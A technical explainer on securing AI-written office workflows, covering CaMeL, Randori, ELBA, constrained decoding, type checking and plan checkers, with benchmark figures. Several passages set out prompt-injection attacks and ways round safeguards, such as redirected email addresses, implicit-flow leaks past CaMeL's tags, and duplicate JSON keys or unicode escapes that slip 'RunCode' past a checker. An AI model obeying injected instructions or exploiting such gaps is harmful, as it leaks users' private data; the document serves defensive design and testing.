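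Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. In 120 trials an ordinary task came with hidden malicious instructions, and in another 11 the user asked for secrets directly or under a false pretext. With the container, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked a secret. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. The container did not prevent useful work. Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3 per cent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's improvement may be an artefact of the test's limits on time and turns.

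TACIT does not stop a program from leaking information through timing, for example by running longer when a salary is high. It also can't control what outside commands do once a program starts them. *LACUNA* (2026) uses the same kind of type checking to limit generated code to the permissions available at the point where it will run. Code without network permission cannot send what it reads, even if the model follows a malicious instruction.

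In the office library, ReadTable could mark payroll data as private, and every later node could mark its output as private if any of its inputs were. SendMessage would then block any message marked private from going to anyone outside the payroll department. A checker could follow the marks along the wires before the workflow ran. In the greeting workflow, the message has to stay marked as private even though its text contains no salary.

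The marks will eventually cover something the company wants to publish, such as its total wage bill. A reviewed node, PublishWageBill, could compute that total and remove the mark. TACIT similarly lets programmers declare that a piece of library code is safe, which makes them responsible for proving it. Comparing the wage bill before and after one person joins would still reveal that person's salary, so PublishWageBill might release only one figure a year.

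### Fixed recipients and human approval

A simpler remedy is to let SendMessage send only to people in the company directory. The list of allowed recipients should exclude group addresses that might include outsiders, and the mail system should block automatic forwarding. Invoices to customers would need a separate node that takes an invoice number, finds the customer's address and fills in a fixed template. This list does not stop a workflow from sending salaries to the wrong colleague, so the company may still need the marks.

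Asking a person to approve each message is more flexible, but Odersky and colleagues warn that frequent confirmations cause fatigue and that people tend to ignore them. If the office sends 300 messages a day and one in 1,000 is a leak, the approver will see about one leak every three days. Zhou and colleagues suggest using automatic rules to reduce the number of approvals. Messages that the rules can show to be harmless go out immediately, and a person sees only the rest. The approver should see the final text and address, because a workflow may take either from a table while it runs.

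### How CaMeL tracks data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that combines a restricted language with labels on data and human approval. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model obeys them.

CaMeL builds on software developer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot change the plan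 but can change the address, so the assistant follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL handles such a request in several steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter turns the program into a tree and carries it out piece by piece. Tools such as "send an email" are functions the program can call.
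3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags values with where they came from and who may read them, and it tracks which values the program derived from which others.
5. Security policies use these tags to decide whether a tool call can go ahead.

In the example, Bob's address comes from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. If the address is not on a list of known addresses, CaMeL can prompt the user before sending anything. The design also helps privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model never sees the notes, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

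Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write the security policies and keep them up to date, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving all of them. Willison, who considers CaMeL the first credible defence of its kind, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### CaMeL's results

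AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives AI agents office-style tasks and hides attacks in the data they read. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The table shows how many of the 48 runs succeeded when there was no attack.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 | 34 |
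| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, with checks always on | 36 | 31 |

With only 16 different tasks, small differences mean little, but CaMeL clearly completed many fewer tasks with its policies on. In the attacked runs that finished, five of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none of 588 succeeded with them. Few attacks succeeded even without the policies because CaMeL still separated the two models. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that an ordinary plan for the task would never contain.

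Two of the five successful attacks were in this supposedly easy group. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so its plan became an interpreter for whatever the attacker put in the file.

In CaMeL's original evaluation, two attacks counted as successful. In one, the user again asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent merely quoted a hotel review containing the text that the benchmark searched for. Tracking where data came from can't prevent the payment attack, because the user did ask the agent to follow the document.

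### Leaks in the tracking

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tags. One is a classic problem with tracking data as a program runs. This is a version for the office:

```
low = True
alert = True
if salary > 100000: low = False
if low: alert = False
if alert: send "high" to an outsider
```

If the salary is high, the third line sets low to False and tags it as secret. The program then skips the change to alert on the fourth line, so alert stays True with no secret tag, and the interpreter allows the message out. If the salary is low, alert becomes False and no message goes out. The outsider can therefore tell which case applies. A node system can avoid this leak if the node that chooses between two values marks its output as private whenever the condition is private, whichever value it chooses.

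The loop that retries a failed program can also leak secrets, because it runs outside CaMeL's interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Twenty such facts are enough to identify any whole-number salary up to a million. Garby and colleagues also found that when an untrusted value was inserted into a piece of text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. An office designer should test DraftMessage for the same mistake, since it mainly inserts values into text.

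Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a language that tracks data through the whole agent, including its retries. A machine-checked proof covers every program in the language, although a program can still reveal information by failing to finish. Randori, which is written in LLMbda, tries its programs on artificial data first, so its retries reveal nothing about the real data.

Randori's planner can also mark certain outside data as trusted in advance, such as a bill the user has asked it to pay. Without this option, successful runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Allowing it weakened security slightly. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both when an attacker replaced a file containing payment instructions.

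Fides, another system that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups with CaMeL, has an optional exception for values with only a few possibilities, such as yes or no. One such value reveals little, but a reviewer cannot easily tell whether it is harmless or part of a larger leak.

ELBA, a 2026 system by Zhou and colleagues, makes agents write programs in Haskell and uses the language's existing type checker to reject any program whose types do not fit the policy. Unlike CaMeL, it lets an agent read data before deciding what to do next. On AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on.

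The four models in that comparison resisted all 105 of the benchmark's attacks even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues ran a harder test in which they forced the part of the agent that read an attack to obey it. Up to 42 per cent of the attacks then succeeded without policies, and none of 735 succeeded against any model with them. The policies also blocked legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, completed 351 tasks with the policies, down from 523 without them.

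### Nodes made from existing nodes

A library rarely stays the same. Staff who build the same workflow every week will want it as a single node, and some synthesisers create such nodes themselves. DreamCoder, built by Ellis and colleagues, collects the programs that worked, looks for pieces they have in common, and adds the pieces that make the whole collection shortest. It also considers equivalent ways to write each program, because two programs may share an idea without sharing any text.

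In one case, DreamCoder stored about 10^14 ways to rewrite a set of programs in a structure with a million entries. From these it rediscovered "map", a standard operation that applies a function to every item in a list. Over 109 list problems, it built a library of around 20 operations, some of which used operations it had learned earlier.

Since a packaged node adds no function or effect, it cannot invalidate a proof about what the library's programs can compute or cause. But it can undermine any safeguard that depends on a program's length. Suppose a leak needs eight nodes from the eight-node library. It is one of 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million of them at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding it. If someone then packages six of its nodes as one, the leak needs only three nodes from a library of nine. It is now one of 729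 possible sequences, and a synthesiser could easily come across it.

A limit of ten nodes per workflow has the same weakness. If one node packages ten others, and a second packages ten copies of the first, a workflow with ten copies of the second contains 1,000 ordinary nodes. The platform should therefore replace every packaged node with its contents before it counts or checks anything.

DreamCoder chooses nodes by how much they shorten programs, regardless of whether they are safe. An office system using the same rule could turn a common bad habit, such as emailing a whole table when a total would do, into a convenient new node.

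### New primitives and Blender's loops

A new primitive (a node with its own implementation) can change what programs compute or cause. It can also create many new combinations to check. Adding a node that can both bring in private data and send it out would increase the number of pairs in the full office library from 16 to 25.

Blender's history shows how users' needs can bring back a missing ability. Blender (2021) introduced geometry nodes, its system for building 3D shapes from nodes, in version 2.92 on February 25, 2021. The node list for that version contains no loop. A developer later wrote in *Loops in Geometry Nodes [Proposal]* that loops were among the most requested features. The proposal kept a maximum number of repetitions for every loop because users could otherwise easily create endless loops, and no general method could detect them all.

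Blender 4.0, released on November 14, 2023, added the Repeat Zone, which runs a group of nodes a chosen number of times (Blender, 2023). According to Blender's *Geometry Nodes*, the record of the code change, the main purpose was to replace long chains of repeated nodes. The first version had no built-in way to stop early, but users could imitate one with a node that chooses between two values. Version 4.3 added a zone that runs once for each part of a shape, which 80 Level previewed in *Blender 4.3's For Each Element Node Zone Upgrade*.

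Version 5.0 added closures, which let users pass a group of nodes into another group as a value. Blender's *Bundles and Closures* (2025) gives the example of a terrain generator that accepts the user's own method for placing trees. According to the post, closures make debugging harder because a reader can no longer follow the nodes from left to right. Closures can also call themselves, up to a depth limit that users can change in their preferences (Blender, *Node Closures*).

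A model that writes office workflows should not set its own limits, though artists reasonably can. A company that restricts a program synthesiser should expect requests for loops, and having a bounded loop ready is better than adding an unlimited one in a hurry.

### Reviewing an addition

A company can use the same procedure for every proposed node:

1. Find out whether the node is a package of existing nodes or a new primitive. If it is a package, replace it with its contents and check those, then review any rule or test that depends on program length.
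2. For a primitive, write down everything it can read, change or send under every setting.
3. Repeat the node-by-node proofs, such as the proof that no workflow changes a stored table.
4. Add the node to the table of dangerous pairs, and look for larger combinations that include it.
5. Check that private data stays marked when it passes through the node.
6. Run a saved collection of harmful and useful workflows. The platform should still refuse the harmful ones and accept the useful ones.
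7. Record who needs the node and why. Repeat the review when its code or any outside service it uses changes, and remove the node if people stop using it.

Suppose staff ask for TranslateMessage, a new primitive that sends text to a translation service outside the company. It changes no stored table, but it could wait forever for a reply, so it needs a time limit. It also forms a new dangerous pair with ReadTable, even if nobody sends the translated message, because the service has already received the text. If the translation comes back without a private mark, SendMessage will treat it as public.

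The company could make TranslateMessage refuse private text, or it could translate that text with a model on its own machines and mark the result as private. TACIT uses the second approach for its language-model function, which has one version for ordinary text and another for Classified text.

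## Enforcing the restriction

A platform can keep RunCode out of its workflows by blocking the name while the model is writing, rejecting any finished workflow that contains it, or running workflows on an interpreter that doesn't implement it. All three methods work whatever the model outputs, provided the software that enforces them is correct.

| Where | What happens to RunCode | What must be free of error |
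|---|---|---|
| While the model writes | The model cannot output the name | The grammar, the parser that follows it, and the code that applies it to every piece of output |
| Before the workflow runs | A checker refuses the whole workflow | The checker, its description of each node, and the step that hands the checked workflow to the interpreter |
| In the interpreter | The interpreter finds no implementation | The interpreter and the implementation of every permitted node |

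The components in the last row matter regardless of where the platform enforces its rules, because checking the text can't help if the code behind Sort deletes files. The interpreter is therefore the best place to start enforcing a ban on a whole node, since it adds nothing new to trust. It also applies the ban to workflows that the model did not write, such as one that a user imports from a file.

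An interpreter should look up nodes in a fixed table. If it accepts any function in the host language with a matching name, a workflow can call functions that nobody put in the library. It should also look up every name before it runs the first node. Otherwise, a workflow with SendMessage in third place and RunCode in fourth could send its message and then fail because RunCode isn't in the table.

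Leaving a building block unimplemented cannot prevent the salary leak, because ReadTable and SendMessage both have to exist. The platform has to enforce rules about combinations of building blocks, either before the workflow runs or while it runs.

### Masking the model's output

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. Constrained decoding controls which tokens it can choose. The designer first writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines every legal output. A very small one for office workflows might be:

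```
workflow → node "." | node "," workflow
node     → "ReadTable" | "Filter" | "Sort" | "SendMessage"
```

The arrow means "can be" and the vertical bar means "or", so a workflow is a list of nodes with commas between them and a full stop at the end. A real grammar would also cover settings. Generation then repeats these steps:

1. The model reads the request and the text so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
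2. A parser works out which tokens could come next in a legal workflow. After "ReadTable", only a comma or a full stop could.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. The list of permitted and blocked tokens is called the mask.
4. The software divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It picks a token at random using the new probabilities and adds it to the text. The parser permits the token that ends the output only when the workflow is complete.

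The text starts empty, and after each step it is still a prefix of some legal workflow. By induction, every finished output is legal. If the model reaches its length limit before finishing, the output may be an incomplete workflow.

A grammar can restrict values as well as names. In one of Louf's examples, the model can only write a refund amount from 0 to 500. In another, the grammar depends on who is asking, so an employee who may see only one region's sales gets queries for that region alone. The office's grammar could list only the tables that each employee may read.

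Suppose the model has to choose its next node, and each name is a single token.

| Next node | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| RunCode | 0.90 | 0 |
| Filter | 0.06 | 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Sort | 0.04 | 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.40 |

The output is now legal, but the model had put 90 per cent of its probability on something else. If the task needed code, neither Filter nor Sort can do it, and nothing in the finished workflow shows that the mask changed the output. The grammar should therefore include a way to answer that the task is impossible with these nodes. The platform could also record how much probability the mask removed, and ask a person to review any workflow where most of the probability was removed.

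### Why masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can also change how often the model chooses each of two legal options. Suppose a workflow can start with A or B, and the model gives them equal probability. If the model continues without masking, 1 per cent of the workflows that start with A are legal, compared with 99 per cent of those that start with B.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 workflows without a mask, and the illegal ones are discarded. About 500 start with A, of which 5 are legal, and about 500 start with B, of which 495 are legal. A therefore opens 5 of the 500 legal workflows, or 1 per cent. With masking, A opens about half of the workflows, because the mask blocks a token only if no legal ending can follow it, and a legal ending can follow either A or B.

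This can make a harmful legal workflow more common, even though every output is still guaranteed to be legal. If the only legal way to continue from A is to email the salary table to a colleague, masking raises the frequency of that email from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. A company that tests its assistant without the mask could badly underestimate how often the email will be sent.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the effect with the model Mixtral. When they asked for a string of 0s and 1s that ended in 1, it produced one about 90 per cent of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Only 30 per cent of the outputs then ended in 1, because every output that started with 0 had to continue as 00000.

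The correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a legal output. This gives 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for A and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for B. Renormalising gives the correct probabilities of 1 per cent and 99 per cent. But computing the chance of a legal output exactly would require summing over every possible continuation.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, uses earlier outputs to estimate the chance that each permitted token leads to a legal ending. It starts by treating every permitted token as certain to do so, so it generates its first output the same way as ordinary masking. After each output, it goes back along the tokens, adds up the probability that the mask blocked at each point, and lowers its estimates to match. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the correct values as the number of outputs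 grows.

ASAp can take a long time to improve its distribution. In tests with the model Mistral 7B, which generated 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems, the distribution had hardly improved on some problems by the end. On one problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking only 12 times, but on another, ASAp produced one 69 times and masking 363 times.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHIM, a much faster approximation. SHIM learns from 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar which parser positions tend to lead to legal endings, then uses a small statistical model to adjust the probabilities of permitted tokens. On 14 small grammars, one version averaged 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. SHIM's main versions were four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking, measured by a standard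 statistical distance.

On a full SQL grammar, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output, while SHIM needed 3 to 4 seconds. But the test covered only four queries, and plain masking gave the best distribution on one of them. SHIM only adjusts tokens that the mask already permits, so a mistake in it can make outputs worse but not illegal.

Discarding illegal outputs gives the correct distribution without any estimates, but it wastes attempts. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) presents a version that avoids beginnings already known to fail. In a small trial by Özgü and colleagues, this version still rejected 44 to 62 per cent of its attempts.

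### Faster grammar engines

Testing every token in the vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the software that builds the mask does much of this testing in advance. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for AI agents, whose required format can change partway through an output. The engine prepares grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines and adds almost no time to a request.

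*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which masking slowed two small models by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.27, though the researchers had predicted a factor of at least 2. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 1,155 tokens a second to 908 with eight requests at a time. The test used JSON, a simple format for structured data, and more complicated grammars are harder to handle. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) used XGrammar-2 because its researchers found no other engine that could process their most complex grammars.

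A highly optimised engine is also harder to review than an ordinary parser. Running an ordinary parser on the finished workflow takes little time and catches disallowed building blocks that the engine has let through.

### Constraining types

An ordinary grammar can require SendMessage to have a recipient, but a type rule is generally needed to ensure that the recipient came from a directory lookup several nodes earlier. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) applied type rules while models generated TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. On average, 94 per cent of the compilation errors in the models' code came from failed type checks and only 6 per cent from syntax.

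The system has to determine whether a partial program can still be completed with the right types. In one example, the model CodeLlama had started a call to a function that takes text, and had written the name of a variable that holds a number. Without the restriction, the model went on to the next argument, which made the call invalid. With it, the system searched for operations that turn a number into text, found one called toString, and steered the model towards it.

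Building a full mask with these type rules was so slow that every test problem exceeded the five-minute limit. Mündler and colleagues instead check only the token the model picks, and have it pick another if that one fails. In their measurements with one small model, the first choice passed 99.4 per cent of the time. When the models wrote programs from scratch, compilation errors fell by 74.8 per cent on one set of exercises and 56.0 per cent on another, while generation took 39 and 52 per cent longer, respectively.

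The type checker had 11,249 lines of code and about 400 tests, while TypeScript's own compiler has more than 427,000 lines, so the checker supported only part of the language. Mündler and colleagues allowed for this by regenerating only the programs that had failed to compile. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* reports that when a retest applied the constraint to every program, fewer programs worked than without it.

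One reason was that the checker rejected valid programs. Of 4,231 programs that were generated without the constraint and compiled, it rejected 982. One of them called a function named isPalindrome before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the checker did not. Under the constraint, the model wrote "is", the checker blocked the rest of the name, and the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The resulting program had correct types but gave wrong answers.

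For safety, a checker that accepts too much is worse than one that rejects too much. In the retest, 0.69 per cent of constrained programs were invalid for reasons other than reaching a time or length limit. That is a good result for avoiding compilation errors, since the compiler catches the rest. If an office mask handled 20,000 requests a day and failed to block forbidden workflows at the same rate, it would let through 138 a day. The platform should check the finished workflow even if it has masked every token.

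### Checking a finished workflow

Checking afterwards is easier than masking because the whole workflow is available. A node can refer to something defined later, and the checker doesn't have to handle half-written settings. Checking also works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities. The disadvantage is that a workflow may fail the check at its last node, after the model has written the whole workflow.

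*Deterministic Compilation for Structured LLM Workflows* describes a system much like the office assistant. The model writes a plan in JSON that lists nodes, settings and connections. Before anything runs, the system checks that:

- every node is in the library;
- every connection joins nodes that exist in the plan;
- the types at both ends of each connection match;
- each node has the right number of inputs;
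- each node has all its required settings;
- no node is left unconnected;
- the connections contain no cycle.

If the plan passes, a compiler puts the nodes in order and assembles a Python program from templates that people have already checked. The model writes Python only where a node accepts code as a setting.

These seven checks would accept the salary leak, since its nodes exist and its types match. The office checker needs an eighth check that follows the private marks from ReadTable to SendMessage. That check depends on a correct description of whether each node in between preserves the mark. If someone describes Join as producing public data, the checker will approve a leak even though it is working as designed.

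### Plans that come with proofs

Some rules are hard to check because someone has to work out why a workflow obeys them. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes that the AI system supply the reason itself, as a formal proof that its plan is safe. A small checker then verifies the proof before the plan can run. Finding a proof may be difficult, but checking that each step follows from earlier ones is mechanical.

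The model could, for example, supply a termination proof, as programmers do in NuPRL. To show that a RepeatUntil loop stops, it could name a whole number that falls by at least one on every pass and never goes below zero, such as the count of invoices left to process. The checker would only have to confirm those two facts, so the company would not have to trust the model or its proof.

George Necula and Peter Lee showed in 1996 that this could work for small programs that filter network traffic inside an operating system. Meijer compares the proposal with Java and .NET, which check compiled programs for type errors and forbidden access before running them. These platforms leave some checks until the program is running, such as whether a position in a list exists. Meijer expects AI plans to need a similar mix of checks before and during execution.

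The proof guarantees only what the rule states. Meijer imagines a user who asks an assistant to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. If the rule requires only that neither file exists afterwards, a plan that deletes every text file satisfies it, and that plan is shorter than one that deletes the two files separately. The rule must also require that everything else stays where it was, which specialists call a frame condition. The office would need the same addition for any node that changes tables, since "the duplicate invoices are gone" is also true of an empty table.

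Meijer's article is a design proposal and does not measure how often a model could find such proofs. For the eight ordinary office nodes, the private marks are simple enough for a checker to work out without help, so the company would need supplied proofs only if it allowed more complicated loops or conditions.

### STELP

Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, combine checking before a program runs with controls while it runs. Their system, developed at the bank Capital One, handles Python code written by language models:

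1. Like lackpy, it checks the program's tree against a list of what the company permits.
2. It translates each part into a guarded version that does the same work. A guarded loop counts its passes, for example, and a guarded call checks that its function is on the list.
3. It executes the guarded version piece by piece, and sends calls to outside tools through a separate service with time limits.
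4. If it stops the program, another language model explains the problem so that the first can try again.

The safety test started from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with correct solutions. A language model inserted faults into the solutions, such as endless loops and attempts to read password files, and 470 unsafe programs remained after human review. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1 per cent of the 164 originals. CodeShield, a tool from Meta that looks for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68 per cent of the unsafe programs and allowed 93 per cent of the originals.

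Shinde and colleagues chose the permissions by finding the fewest that would let the safe programs run, so the 98.1 per cent figure is weak evidence of how STELP would treat new programs. The unsafe programs also did not come from an attacker who knew the list and tried to misuse the functions on it. In 311 of the 470 cases, STELP stopped the program because it called a function that was not on the list. Another 24 ended in ordinary errors, such as a value of the wrong type, which counted as successful blocks.

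STELP was fast enough for most uses. Over 262 programs, it added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to the running time, although the mean was 4.93 milliseconds and the worst case was 520 milliseconds. It also produced the correct output in all 361 other tests, which used ordinary programs that stayed within its permissions.

Some of STELP's checks happen too late to stop a program from doing part of its work. In one of the paper's examples, a program looks something up on Wikipedia, adds an entry to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops it at the forbidden line, after the database has changed. A platform that cannot hold such actions back should find every forbidden call before the program starts.

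### How Linux checks eBPF programs

Since 2014, Linux's eBPF system has let people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do jobs such as filtering network traffic. Because a faulty program there could crash the machine or expose everything on it, a component called the verifier checks each program before it runs. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program, tracks the range of values each variable could hold, and rejects any program that might use memory outside its permitted area.

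At first the verifier also rejected every program with a loop, and it limited programs to 4,096 instructions. Programmers who needed ten passes had their compiler write out the same instructions ten times. In 2019, Linux 5.2 let the verifier examine up to a million instructions for privileged users, and Linux 5.3 allowed bounded loops. The verifier simulates each pass of such a loop until the loop ends, and rejects the program if the simulation exceeds the limit. A loop of 1,000 passes with 20 instructions each can use 20,000 instructions of that limit.

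In 2022, Linux 5.17 added a way to repeat code that takes less work to verify. A program can have the kernel run a given function up to about 8 million times. Because the kernel controls the repetition, the verifier does not have to simulate every pass. This resembles a for-each node, whose contents a checker can examine once.

The verifier has had serious errors. In 2017, Jann Horn of Google's security team Project Zero reported one that involved a 32-bit number, all ones in binary, stored in a 64-bit space. When the program ran, the computer filled the other 32 places with zeros, which made the value 4,294,967,295. The verifier filled them with ones, which computers read as −1.

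An attacker could follow this with an instruction to jump if the value was not −1. The verifier treated the jump as impossible and did not check the code at its destination. The value was not −1 when the program ran, so the program jumped to the unchecked code, which was enough to give an ordinary user control of the whole machine.

In 2020, Manfred Paul won a prize at the hacking contest Pwn2Own with an attack that relied on another verifier error, which made it calculate the wrong range for a number. In 2023, Google researchers used Buzzer, a tool that generates random eBPF programs, to discover that the verifier skipped some paths because it wrongly treated them as equivalent to paths it had already checked. By default, many versions of Linux now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.

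An office checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it only examines node names, settings, connections and marks. But each new feature adds something for it to get wrong. If Formula can decide whether SendMessage runs, and the checker tries to predict Formula's result to approve more workflows, it needs the same kind of number tracking that failed in Linux. The checker can avoid this by refusing every workflow that has a path from private data to an outsider.

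### What a reviewer should test

A reviewer can test the interpreter first by writing a workflow that contains RunCode and submitting it directly, bypassing the model, the mask and the checker. The workflow should fail before its first node runs. The reviewer should repeat the test for every way a workflow can enter the system, including imported files and workflows that staff saved before the restriction existed.

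The next test is to break the other layers on purpose. If someone damages the grammar file or the mask software crashes, the platform should stop rather than let the model write freely. It should also refuse any workflow that ended because the model reached a time or token limit. If the workflow format puts one node on each line, an interrupted workflow may look complete. In the retest of type-constrained decoding, the smallest model ran out of time or tokens on about 6 per cent of attempts at its lowest randomness setting. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that constrained models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, even with simple JSON formats.

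Text settings need particular attention because a grammar usually allows any characters between quotation marks, so the mask doesn't restrict what the model writes there. In *Deterministic Compilation for Structured LLM Workflows*, one node accepted a database query as free text. On complex tasks, the model put calculations into the query even when the library had a suitable node for them, and more specific prompts did not stop it. The project's page attributes nearly all the remaining failures to this setting, but in its results only 8 of the 22 failures were in the tests designed around database queries.

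A reviewer can look for the same behaviour by giving the assistant tasks that the permitted nodes cannot do, then reading every text setting in the workflows it writes.

The reviewer should also look for workflows that the checker and the interpreter read differently. Suppose a plan describes one node like this:

```
{"node": "Sort", "node": "RunCode"}
```

When a JSON object contains the same name twice, the JSON standard does not specify which value counts. A checker that uses the first value will approve Sort, while an interpreter that uses the second will run RunCode. Models make this kind of mistake even without an attacker. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, one model wrote conflicting names 66 times in 1,000 documents in TOML, a similar format. Even a complete grammar for TOML does not catch these conflicts.

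JSON also allows a program to write the letter R as \u0052. A checker that searches the raw text for "RunCode" will miss "\u0052unCode", which the interpreter decodes as RunCode. The platform can avoid both problems by parsing the text once, refusing repeated names, and giving the same parsed workflow to the checker and the interpreter. It must then run that copy rather than load the workflow from storage again, because someone may have changed the stored version in the meantime.

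Random testing can find disagreements that nobody thought of, as Buzzer did for Linux. The reviewer generates thousands of workflows, runs the ones that the checker approves on artificial data, and records every table they read and every message they try to send. Any approved workflow that breaks a rule reveals an error in the checker, the interpreter or a node's description. The company should repeat these tests whenever it updates any of these, because changing one can make it disagree with the others.

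## Measuring what the restriction costs

A restricted library makes some requests impossible and others harder. A company can put numbers on this by measuring:

- coverage, the share of real requests that some workflow built from the library could satisfy;
- the success rate, the share of those requests for which the assistant writes a correct workflow;
- program length, the number of nodes the model has to write.

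To measure coverage, the company should collect a list of real requests before the restriction begins, because people stop asking for things an assistant always refuses. Someone who knows the library well then tries to write a workflow for each request. The assistant's failures don't show that a request is impossible, since it may have missed a workflow that exists. If the expert also fails, and nobody can prove that no workflow exists, the request is undecided and coverage has to be reported as a range.

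In one test, Egolf and colleagues asked models to fill gaps in 171 descriptions of how networked computers coordinate, using only expressions from a supplied grammar. GPT-5 solved 136. Together, the three systems in the test solved 157 different tasks, so between 157 and 171 had a solution, and GPT-5 solved 80 to 87 per cent of those. Without the grammar, GPT-5 solved 149, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder solved 133, up from 102 with it. Qwen had broken the grammar in about 30 per cent of its attempts. The restriction apparently kept GPT-5 from solving some tasks even though it never broke the grammar.

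### A worked example

This table uses invented figures for 1,000 office requests. The third library adds a for-each loop and ExchangeRate, two of the safer nodes described earlier.

| Library | Requests it can express | Correct workflows | Success rate | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve nodes | 950 | 760 | 80% | 5 nodes |
| Eight ordinary nodes | 700 | 630 | 90% | 6 nodes |
| Eight ordinary nodes, for-each and ExchangeRate | 850 | 748 | 88% | 5 nodes |

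The eight-node library has the best success rate but completes the fewest requests. Removing nodes also removed the harder requests from the calculation, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the restriction made the assistant more reliable. Suppose that with all twelve nodes the assistant gets 644 of the same 700 requests right, or 92 per cent. Then the restriction has made it slightly worse on requests that both libraries can express.

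The eight-node library completes 63 per cent of all requests, but this combined figure doesn't show whether coverage or the success rate needs improving. A library with 90 per cent coverage and a 70 per cent success rate would also complete 63 per cent. The remedy for low coverage is to add another node, while the remedy for a low success rate is a better model or clearer node descriptions.

Length matters because every extra node is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each node right 98 per cent of the time, it gets all of a five-node workflow right about 90 per cent of the time, but a twenty-node workflow only about 67 per cent of the time. An agent can also run out of steps during a long sequence. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) found that 26 per cent of failed runs had exceeded the step limit when agents could make only one tool call per step, compared with 0.02 per cent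 when they could write Python. Banning unrestricted loops can also lengthen programs. A packaged node counts as one node when measuring length because the model writes only one, although a safety checker still has to unpack it.

The company should choose its nodes using one batch of requests and test them on another. Otherwise, it will only learn that the library suits the requests it was built for. It should also count correct workflows that a policy blocks, since CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with its policies on. With a sample of 200 requests, a coverage figure of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about six points, which is precise enough for a first decision.

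### Anka

A smaller language can raise the success rate if it removes choices that models often get wrong. Al Mazrouei (2025) tested this idea with *Anka*, a new language for transforming tables of data. Anka has only one way to select rows from a table, whereas Python has several. Every operation must name its result, and programs consist of named steps. No model had seen the language before, so the prompt included a guide of about 100 lines.

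The benchmark had 100 tasks, ten of which needed three to five operations in a row. Each model wrote ten programs for each task in each language, and a task counted as solved if at least five worked. On the ten multi-step tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100 per cent in Anka and 60 per cent in Python, while GPT-4o mini scored 86.7 and 60 per cent. The most common error in the failed Python programs was reusing a variable name, which lost an earlier result. Anka's naming rule is meant to prevent this error.

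Claude solved ten tasks in one language and six in the other. If the two languages were equally good, the four tasks with different results would all favour the same language one time in eight. GPT-4o mini's score of 86.7 per cent is impossible on ten tasks that are each either solved or unsolved. Python did better on the ten tasks that Al Mazrouei classed as hard, by 100 per cent to 90. The results also omit 20 tasks designed to trigger common errors, and the overall scores (95.8 per cent for Anka, 91.2 for Python) match an average over the other 80.

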